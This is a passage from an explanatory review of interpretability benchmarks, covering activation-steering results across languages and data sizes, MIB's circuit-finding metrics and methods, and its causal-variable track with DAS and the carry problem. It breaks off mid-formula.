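This may also be why some published results look weaker here. In the test with 50 concepts, Yang and colleagues measured each method's gain in overall score over the unsteered model. On the 9B model, the gain was 1.18 for A-PSR, 1.03 for Prompt Steering, 0.91 for HyperSteer and 0.88 for RePS. A-PSR still beat prompting, but HyperSteer no longer did. The steering prompts also came from a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and may have been better than AxBench's.

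All single-layer methods act at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but halfway through the 9B model. In its own paper, RePS did much better at layer 10 of the 2B model. Differences between the two model sizes could therefore partly reflect the choice of layer.

### Other languages and fewer examples

A vector trained on English answers might not work when the user writes in Korean. Yang and colleagues ran the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and computed

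retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English

where the gain is the rise in the overall score compared with the unsteered model in the same language. They leave out methods whose English gain is below 0.1, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the ratio unstable.

| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
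| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Retention can be high even when a method hardly works. The linear probe has the highest retention on the 9B model, 1.23, but its gain is only 0.21 in English and 0.26 elsewhere.

When retention is low, the concept usually still appears, but the rest of the answer gets worse. On the 2B model, DiffMean raises the concept rating by 0.31 in both English and the other languages, but relevance drops by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. One exception is FLAS, another method with a network shared between concepts. On the 2B model, it raises the concept rating by 1.06 in English but only 0.47 in the other languages.

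Sample efficiency is the share of a method's full improvement that remains when it is trained on 6, 12, 36 or 72 examples per concept instead of 144. HyperSteer and DiffMean keep a relatively large share with few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 need more. HyperSteer has an advantage because its network learns from all the concepts together, so even six examples per concept add up to a large training set. The steering factor also stays at the value chosen for the full training data, which may not suit a vector trained on less.

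A related test used 24 examples per concept and repeated the training with five different samples. A-PSR's average gain on the 9B model was 0.91, below Prompt Steering's 1.06. A-PSR's lead over prompting therefore depends on having enough training data. Prompting needs only a description of the concept, so its result didn't vary with the sample.

### Four narrower benchmarks

SteeringSafety (Siu and colleagues, 2026) steers models towards a fixed set of safety-related behaviours and measures the effect on nine aspects of safety. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence of entanglement, meaning that steering one behaviour can unintentionally change others. A developer who uses a vector to reduce one kind of harmful answer would therefore have to test for other kinds too.

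FaithSteer-BENCH (Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability in deployment by measuring whether a method works under normal conditions, whether the model keeps its abilities, and whether the effect survives changed conditions. Each method runs at one calibrated strength. This resembles real use, where a developer must choose one setting, but it can't show whether a different strength would have given a better trade-off. The benchmark also leaves out side effects on safety and language quality. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that steering results can vary with the inputs and with the data used to build the vector.

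SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, covers several kinds of behaviour and specifies each at different levels of detail. A broad target might be a friendly tone, while a narrow one might be a particular greeting. The benchmark's LLM judge agreed best with people on narrow targets, so small differences between methods on broad targets are less certain.

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. A language classifier checks whether each answer is in the right language, and an LLM judge rates how relevant it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the average language and relevance scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. This is more lenient than AxBench's method, which calculates a score for each answer separately.

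This is the clearest case of a simple direction beating prompting. On Llama-3.1-8B, DiffMean averages 84.5, while an instruction such as "Respond in German" gets 67.7 when written in English and 67.3 when written in the target language. Changing the neurons that respond selectively to a language gets 80.1. Linear probes get 48.6, so good classifiers again make worse steering vectors than differences of averages.

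Prompting still beats DiffMean in six of the 32 languages: Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. In Maltese, the better prompt scores 68.7 and DiffMean 15.6. The English result is odd, since both prompts score only 7.1 and DiffMean scores 95.9, but leaving out English would reduce DiffMean's average lead by only about two points.

The task suits DiffMean better than AxBench's does. Every token of an answer should be in the target language, so adding the same vector at every token is less of a problem than it is for a concept that belongs in one sentence. Gurgurov and colleagues also average over ten million tokens per language, while AxBench uses 144 short examples per concept. However, their prompts are short fixed instructions, and more detailed ones might close some of the gap.

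## How MIB scores methods for finding circuits

MIB's circuit localisation track tests whether a method can find a small part of a network that performs a task on its own. Every task has a known right answer, so the track needs no LLM judge, unlike the steering benchmarks.

### The tasks and the private test set

The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues pair this with a counterfactual sentence in which a third person, Bob, gives the apple. Neither Mary nor John is repeated in that sentence, so neither name is a better completion than the other. Patching between the two sentences therefore identifies the parts of the model that use the repeated name.

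There are three other tasks:

- Arithmetic has sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits, in six phrasings such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?".
- Multiple choice (MCQA) states a fact, for example that a box is brown, and asks which of four lettered colours the box has. The model needs no outside knowledge, only the ability to pick the right letter.
- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) has multiple-choice science questions at school level, split into an Easy and a Challenge set.

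The benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Looking for a circuit makes little sense if the model can't do the task. GPT-2, for example, gets 92% of the IOI sentences right but only 3% of the ARC questions. The circuit results therefore cover 11 of the possible pairs of model and task, with all four models tested on IOI but only Llama on arithmetic and ARC Challenge.

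Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set for each task. The private IOI set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test data, so a circuit that only works for particular names should do badly. It has 1,000 examples, but the private MCQA set has only 50, so small differences on MCQA are weak evidence that one method is better than another. To enter, researchers upload either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits with size limits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections.

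### Faithfulness

The components in a circuit are called nodes, and the connections between them are called edges. To test a circuit, MIB patches every edge outside the circuit with that edge's counterfactual value, then measures the logit difference m. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. In the example, m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

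Faithfulness compares the circuit's logit difference with that of the full model:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge has its counterfactual value. If m is 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the network's preference for "Mary".

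Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some attention heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the right name, so a circuit without them can give "Mary" a larger lead than the full model does. If m is 5 for such a circuit, f is 1.25.

A circuit can leave out attention heads that work against the task if the aim is to find the parts of the model that help with it, but must include them if the aim is to explain how the model behaves, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both aims, and so defined a separate score for each.

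### CPR and CMD

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from the full model's behaviour, and 0 is best:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that a method builds when it may use a share k of the model's edges, and both integrals run from k = 0 to 1. They cover many sizes because a circuit-finding method usually ranks edges and leaves the researcher to choose the cutoff, and a single cutoff could favour one method by accident. Faithfulness is also hard to interpret without the circuit's size, since a circuit that contains almost the whole network will nearly always be faithful.

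MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and approximates the integrals with the trapezoidal rule. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, the rule multiplies the average of the two values by the distance between the sizes, then adds up the results.

Suppose faithfulness is 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.0 at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Over this range,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.85

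The distances from 1 are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so

CMD = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.13

If the circuit with 50% of the edges had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1.0, CPR would be 0.81 and CMD 0.09. Overshooting 1.0 therefore improves CPR by 0.04 and worsens CMD by the same amount.

MIB computes a method's CPR and CMD from different sets of circuits. For CPR, it picks the edges with the highest scores, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For CMD, it picks the edges with the largest absolute scores. This is why the method that Mueller and colleagues rank first can have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2, even though CPR can't differ from 1 by more than the CMD when both come from the same set of circuits. A method that does well on both has therefore not found one circuit that satisfies both aims.

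The integrals also give small circuits little weight. With MIB's ten sizes, the circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges account for 85% of each score, and the six circuits with 5% or less account for about 7%. A method whose circuits did nothing up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the curve ends at the full model, where f is 1. Random circuits on GPT-2 get exactly these scores.

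### Comparing circuits made of different parts

Some methods select edges, others select whole nodes or single neurons, which here means single entries of a node's output vector. MIB converts all of these into a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|

The sum runs over all edges (u, v) in the circuit. Nᵤ is the set of neurons in the node u where the edge starts, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if all of u's neurons are in the circuit, and as 0.25 if a quarter of them are. In the second case, 100 outgoing edges from u add 25 to the sum.

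Counting a node as all of its outgoing edges makes circuit sizes comparable, but it puts node-based methods at a disadvantage. A node that matters for only one later component still adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

### How the methods rank edges

Edge activation patching measures the effect of each edge directly:

1. Run the model on the original and the counterfactual sentence and store every component's output.
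2. Choose one edge, for example from an attention head in layer 5 to the MLP in layer 8.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the MLP the head's counterfactual output instead of the original one.
4. Record how much the logit difference changes, and repeat this for every other edge.

Edge patching gives an exact result for each edge, but it needs a separate run per edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, and edge patching was feasible only on the two smallest of the four models.

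Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

(aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and the counterfactual input, and aᵥ is the input of v. The gradient ∂m/∂aᵥ measures how fast the logit difference changes when the input of v changes slightly. If u's output differs by 3 units and the logit difference rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all edges, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges.

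The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate as a component's output changes, but often it doesn't. In an invented example, the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of output up to 4 units and then stays flat. The output is 10 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching changes the logit difference by 4, but EAP estimates no effect because the gradient at 10 is zero.

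EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradients at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 10 gives the correct effect of 4. There are two versions:

- EAP-IG-inputs mixes the two inputs at the model's first layer, in several proportions, and lets the network compute everything that follows. Mueller and colleagues use five steps, so it takes about five times as long as EAP.
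- EAP-IG-activations mixes the hidden vectors at each layer separately. With five steps and the 12 layers of GPT-2, this takes 60 passes.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which edges to keep. It gives each edge a trainable number θ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. In each training step, an edge keeps its original value, gets its counterfactual value or gets a random mixture of the two. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while penalising the number of edges. Because UGS changes many edges together, it can account for how they interact. But an 80-gigabyte GPU doesn't have enough memory to run it on Gemma or Llama.

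Information flow routes (IFR) gives an edge from u to v a high score if the output of u makes up a large part of the input of v. It needs only the vectors from an ordinary run, with no counterfactual inputs or gradients, but it doesn't test whether the information affects the answer. The scores of all edges into one node add up to 1, which makes scores at different nodes hard to compare. MIB therefore builds IFR circuits by greedy search, starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit. For the other methods, it takes the top edges from the whole network.

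### The results

The table shows scores on the public test sets, with counterfactual values as replacements. The last column comes from a fifth model with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 IOI, CMD | Qwen IOI, CMD | GPT-2 IOI, CPR | Known circuit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
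| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall. Its advantage is much clearer on CPR than on CMD. Averaged over the 11 pairs of model and task, its CPR is 1.56, against 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for EAP. Its average CMD of 0.068 is only slightly better than EAP's 0.075, and EAP needs about a fifth of the computation. Without the IOI result on Qwen, EAP would have a slightly better average CMD.

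IFR does much worse than the gradient methods, and on Llama's IOI circuit its CMD of 0.83 is worse than random. The size of a contribution to a node's input is apparently a poor predictor of how much it matters for the answer.

The node-based versions of attribution patching also do badly, perhaps partly because the weighted edge count prevents them from building circuits as sparse as those made of edges.

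### Why exact patching can do worse than guessing

The right circuit is unknown for the four ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench method to train a small transformer to perform IOI with a known circuit. It has six layers with four attention heads each. For this model, AUROC measures how well a method's scores separate edges inside the circuit from edges outside it.

Exact edge patching gets 0.28 on this model, so it usually ranks the right edges below the wrong ones. Random scores should average 0.5 but get 0.44, so chance can apparently shift the result by several hundredths when there are few circuit edges. This makes the order of the methods between 0.71 and 0.81 uncertain, but the result for exact patching is too low to attribute to chance.

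Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for edge patching's poor results on this model and on Qwen. They used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and it changes one edge at a time, so it can miss what happens when several edges change together.

Having too few examples doesn't explain the InterpBench result well. It would make the scores noisier, which should move AUROC towards 0.5 rather than far below it. Node attribution patching is also fast enough that it can be run on many examples, yet its AUROC is only 0.30.

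The other explanation is better supported in general, but it doesn't fit this result well either. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how changing one part at a time can mislead. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the output and backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Patching the main heads activates the backups, so the main heads scored only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers stopped other components from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

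However, exact patching gets its best results on GPT-2, the model known to have these backups. EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge separately, yet they get between 0.71 and 0.81 on the known circuit. Scoring edges separately would therefore have to harm exact measurements more than approximate ones. This is possible, since a gradient describes a very small change, which may not activate a backup. Mueller and colleagues don't test it.

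The sign of the scores might also explain exact patching's low AUROC. Reversing its ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.72, about the same as EAP-IG-inputs. The low AUROC could arise if many edges in the circuit had negative effects and the evaluation ranked them below edges with no effect. Ranking the edges by the absolute value of their effects would be a simple check.

On Qwen, the evidence is mixed on whether accounting for interactions between edges helps. UGS, which changes many edges together, has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI, far better than the 0.49 of exact patching. But EAP-IG-inputs, which doesn't account for interactions, does at least as well on IOI and better on MCQA, where its CMD is 0.08 against 0.20 for UGS.

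### How much depends on the replacement values

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders objected that the same circuit can look faithful or unfaithful depending on the metric and on the ablation, the method used to disable the rest of the model. For example, an ablation can replace an edge's value with its counterfactual value or with its average over many inputs. The choice of counterfactual also affects what the circuit has to do. If the counterfactual replaces "Mary" with a random name, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is easier than choosing between Mary and John.

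MIB tests every method with the same counterfactual for each example and the same metric, the logit difference. This makes the comparison between methods consistent, but a different counterfactual or metric could produce a different ranking. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the counterfactual, partly defines the task.

Mueller and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values affects EAP's scores. They ran it with three kinds: counterfactual values, averages, and "optimal" values trained to harm task performance as little as possible. On GPT-2, counterfactual values did much better, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimal values. But they point out that this test uses counterfactual values, so it favours circuits found with them. Counterfactual values had no such advantage on the model with a known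 circuit, where the evaluation needs no replacement values. The AUROC there was 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimal values.

The logit difference also leaves out every token except the two it compares. On IOI, Llama always ranks the right name above the other one, but it outputs the right name as its next token only 71% of the time. A circuit could therefore have a faithfulness of 1 without including the parts that make Llama output a different token.

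### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

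They tested these on IOI with GPT-2 and Qwen, and on MCQA with Qwen. On the private test set, the hybrid had an average CPR of 1.83 and EAP-IG-inputs had 1.59, while both had an average CMD of 0.03. Combining methods therefore produced circuits that performed the task more strongly but did not match the full model's behaviour more closely.

The size of the CPR gain is uncertain. For the baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, on the MCQA task with Qwen, Mondorf and colleagues report a private score of 1.15, while Mueller and colleagues report 1.61. With 1.61, the baseline's average would be 1.74 and most of the gain would disappear. The 1.61 may be a misprint, since the public score is 1.16.

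Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to build a circuit from them. They computed the scores on ten samples of the training data and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2's IOI task were positive in some samples and negative in others. For Qwen's MCQA task, the share was 6.5%. They tried three changes:

- Bootstrapping recomputes the scores on random resamples of the data and drops edges whose sign is uncertain.
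- A positive-negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest with the largest scores of either sign.
- Integer linear programming chooses all edges together. It maximises their total score, subject to a size limit and the condition that the edges connect the input to the output.

The first change, bootstrapping, improved CPR on the validation data in all six pairs of model and task when used alone, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on IOI. But it worsened Qwen's CMD on the same task, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285. A plausible reason is that the filtered circuits contain too few of the edges that work against the right answer.

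On the public test set, Nikankin and colleagues' best combination for each metric beat their baseline in four of six cases each for CMD and CPR, mostly by small margins. Integer programming was much better than greedy search at maximising the total score of the edges, but the circuits it found were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the edge scores are probably the limiting factor.

Their baseline also shows how much a circuit's score can depend on how the circuit is built. It uses EAP-IG scores with greedy search and gets a CPR of 5.62 for Gemma on the IOI task, while Mueller and colleagues report 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs. For GPT-2, the values are 2.49 and 1.85. These differences are larger than any of the gains on the test set, so a new method's CPR means little unless the researchers also rerun the baseline with the same code.

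On the private test set, a combination of all three changes had CMDs of 0.08 or less in eight of nine cases. The exception was MCQA on Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. On the IOI task, its method, Isolating Path Effects, had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen. Exact edge patching had similar CMDs of 0.02 and 0.49. Something about Qwen may therefore make it hard to build circuits from the exact effects of single edges or paths, however many examples are used.

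Arad and colleagues find "no clear winner" because the best method depends on the metric. They didn't compare running times. Their tables list the submissions' private scores alongside baseline scores that match MIB's public results, so differences of 0.01 are too small to rely on.

### New methods and scores in 2026

Several papers use MIB to test alternatives to gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, another rule for assigning importance, and tests it on Llama with MIB's CMD score. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families.

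*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries to avoid finding circuits from scratch for every model and task. It trains a graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input, on circuits with known labels, then applies it to new model-task pairs. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and don't claim their method is the best.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a method and new scores. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives every component a trainable number that determines how often it appears in randomly drawn sets. It patches all the components in a set together, measures the effect and adjusts the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely. It can also hold some later components at their original values, so that backup components can't compensate for the patched ones. The sets start large and shrink during training. Large sets reveal effects that appear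 only when several components change together, and small ones help to distinguish between the members of a good set. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of components.

They also criticise MIB's scores for rewarding the wrong circuits. CPR and CMD give the range from 1% to 2% of the components the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, although nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by 50%. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) uses a logarithmic scale for size, which gives small circuits more weight. In an example on Qwen3-1.7B, one method recovers the behaviour with fewer components than another, which also overshoots. CPR and CMD rank the second method higher, while CRS ranks the first higher.

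Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient for a task when the rest of the model is patched. It doesn't show whether the model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add two measures:

kill = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

net = min(1, kill) − average damage to other tasks

"N without C" means the full model with only the circuit patched. The damage to each other task is the kill value computed on that task, or 0 if patching improves it. Suppose patching an IOI circuit does 90% as much damage to IOI as patching everything would, and an average of 50% as much on the other tasks. Kill is 0.9, but net is only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because the model uses much of the circuit for many things.

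On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, on kill, net and CMD. The claim doesn't cover CPR, which rewards overshooting. The other JuntaLearner experiments used only attention heads as candidates, so they don't show how well it ranks MLPs or single edges.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) could make such comparisons easier. It is a software library that runs thirteen circuit-finding algorithms through one interface and evaluates their circuits with six diagnostics and matched baselines.

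Even a perfect circuit in MIB is only a list of edges, which doesn't explain what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test how well a method locates a circuit, but not how well the circuit is explained. The paper introduces a benchmark in which language model agents must explain the components of InterpBench circuits and how they work together.

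## How MIB scores methods for finding causal variables

In MIB's causal variable track, researchers write down an algorithm that a model might use for a task. Each method then has to find where the model's hidden vectors hold one of the algorithm's variables.

### Causal abstraction and the carry

For adding two-digit numbers, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in school:

- The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
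- The last digit of the answer is the last digit of that sum.
- The rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

In the earlier example, inserting the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 changes the algorithm's output from 42 to 32. This is an interchange intervention because it replaces a variable's value with its value from another input.

If swapping the corresponding features makes the language model output 32 too, the pair counts as a match. An output of 42 would mean the swap had no effect. An output of 77, the answer to 30 + 47, would mean the features held the whole answer instead of just the carry.

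If the algorithm and the model agree under all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model. This requires more than giving the same answers, because a model could add correctly without computing a carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often they agree:

IIA = pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output after the swap / all pairs

MIB leaves out pairs where the model gets either original question wrong, so the scores don't show whether the algorithm explains the model's mistakes.

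### Featurisers

The carry is unlikely to occupy one entry of a hidden vector by itself. MIB therefore lets each method rewrite the vector in new coordinates with a featuriser, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. The featuriser must be invertible, so that converting a vector to the new coordinates and back changes nothing.

Suppose a hidden vector has two entries, and a method picks the direction (0.6, 0.8) as the one that encodes the carry. The vector is (5, 0) for the original input and (0, 5) for the counterfactual one, so their values along the direction are 3 and 4. Replacing the original value with the counterfactual one adds one unit of the direction to the original vector, which gives (5.6, 0.8). The component at right angles to the direction does not change.

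MIB compares five ways to construct and select features:

| Method | Features | What the algorithm's outputs help to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | All entries of the hidden vector | Only the token position |
| DBM | Single entries | Which entries to swap |
| DBM on PCA | Directions along which the hidden vectors vary most | Which directions to swap |
| DBM on SAE | Features of a published SAE | Which features to swap |
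| DAS | Directions learned for this variable | The directions themselves |

DBM (differential binary masking) gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its value comes from the counterfactual run. Training adjusts these numbers to make the model's output match the algorithm's, and gradually pushes each number towards 0 or 1. The result is a list of features to swap.

DAS uses the same training signal to learn k directions at right angles to one another. It minimises

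−log P(algorithm's output | original input, features swapped along the k directions)

where P is the language model's probability. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains, the language model and the algorithm stay frozen, and only the alignment between them changes. MIB sets k by hand. It is 16 for the carry, for example, and an eighth of the length of the residual stream vector for the attributes in RAVEL.

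PCA and SAEs construct their features without using the algorithm, but DBM needs the algorithm to select among them. The SAE results in MIB therefore don't depend on automatic labels, which were part of the problem in AxBench.

### The scores

Except on IOI, each method works on the residual stream at a few chosen token positions. Mueller and colleagues take the best position's score at each layer, then report the average over layers and the best layer's score. The table shows IIA in per cent, with the best layer's score in brackets.

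| Method | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Continent, Gemma-2 | Country, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) |
| DBM | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) |
| DBM on PCA | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) |
| DBM on SAE | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) |
| Full vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) |

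The first two columns come from the multiple-choice task (MCQA), and the last two from RAVEL.

DAS has the highest average in every column. But the average includes layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, so even a perfect method could score well below 100. The best layer's score avoids this problem, but it is the highest of many scores, so it partly reflects luck, particularly on MCQA, which has only 50 test questions.

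### Separating the answer's position from its letter

For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the options are labeled A to D and the right answer is D. In the counterfactual question, the options are labeled P to S and the right answer is the second option, Q. Inserting the counterfactual position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while inserting the counterfactual letter should make it answer Q.

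The model's prediction depends only on the last token's hidden vector after the last layer, so replacing that whole vector always makes the model answer Q. Replacing the full vector is therefore guaranteed to score 100% for the answer letter, and this score doesn't show that the method has isolated anything. The same swap fails the test for position, where the correct output is B.

A method can also get some of the position pairs right without finding the position. MIB averages over three kinds of counterfactual, which change only the position, only the letters, or both. If only the position changes, copying the finished answer gives the expected output. If only the letters change, the expected output is the original answer, so a swap that has no effect counts as correct. Either strategy alone scores about 33%. The full vector's average of 44% is not much higher, while DAS reaches 77%.

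The full vector still gets 77% at its best layer, plausibly because a middle layer can hold the position at a token where the model hasn't looked up the letter yet, so replacing the whole vector transfers little else that matters. DAS can separate the two variables at many layers, including ones that hold both. In Gemma, it finds the position in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token of the prompt.

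### RAVEL

RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB includes as a fifth task in this track, tests the same kind of separation on facts about cities. The model completes prompts about a city's country, continent or language, such as "Paris is on the continent of". In the algorithm, each city has one variable for each attribute, and the prompt determines which one the model outputs.

Suppose researchers insert Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris. If the prompt asks for the country, the model should now answer "Japan". If it asks for the continent, the answer should still be "Europe". Replacing the whole vector at the city's name may turn Paris into Tokyo in every respect, which gives the right country but the wrong continent.

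Half of the original prompts are about the attribute that the swap targets, and half are about another one. A swap that changes either every attribute or none should therefore score about 50%. The score can be somewhat higher because some cities share attributes. For example, inserting Rome's continent into a prompt about Paris should still give "Europe".

The separation is only partial when measured against 50%. DAS averages 75% for the continent and 57% for the country on Gemma, and its results on Llama are almost the same. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the country is harder to separate than the other attributes, which makes sense because a city's country determines its continent and usually its language.

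Results also depend on the type of counterfactual. Half of the counterfactual prompts ask for a different attribute, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking anything. DAS isolates the country well in layers 18 and 19 of Gemma with the attribute prompts but generally does worse with the Wikipedia sentences. This suggests that part of what DAS learns depends on the form of the question.

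A version of DAS also ranked first in the original *RAVEL* experiments on Llama2-7B. A multi-task training objective improved both DBM and DAS in those experiments, so both methods may be able to do better than their plain versions.

### The carry that no method finds

The carry scores overstate how well methods find the carry variable. Half of the pairs are random, like 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The other half are built so that the carry changes but most other things stay the same, like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 changes the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. A method can pass on pairs like this by copying the finished tens digit, even if the model has no carry variable.

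Random pairs distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. Copying the tens digit from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives 72, while copying the carry gives 32. Both the full vector and DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers on the constructed pairs, but they failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features these methods found probably hold the tens digit of the answer.

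Copying the tens digit would score about 50% over both kinds of pairs. Changing nothing would score about 25%, because half of the random pairs have the same carry. DAS's 65% at its best layer is therefore weak evidence of a carry. On Gemma, all five methods average between 29% and 33%, and DAS gets 35% at its best layer, below DBM's 43%.

The failure may be due to the algorithm rather than the methods. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions can capture. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token, while Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, so the two models may add differently.

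A model might also use different procedures for different sums, and then no single algorithm would fit all pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes combining several algorithms, each active on different inputs. Its experiments also show that a perfect score can be uninformative. When GPT-2 Small added three numbers, an algorithm whose intermediate variable is the finished sum matched the model perfectly at every layer, but that algorithm doesn't explain how the model adds.

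### Position and token signals in GPT-2

IOI uses a different score, because the algorithm predicts a number instead of a word. Earlier research found four attention heads in GPT-2 that stop the model from repeating the subject, the name of the person who gives something away. Their output depends on the subject's position in the sentence and on which name it is. Mueller and colleagues fitted the formula

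logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 · position signal + 0.768 · token signal

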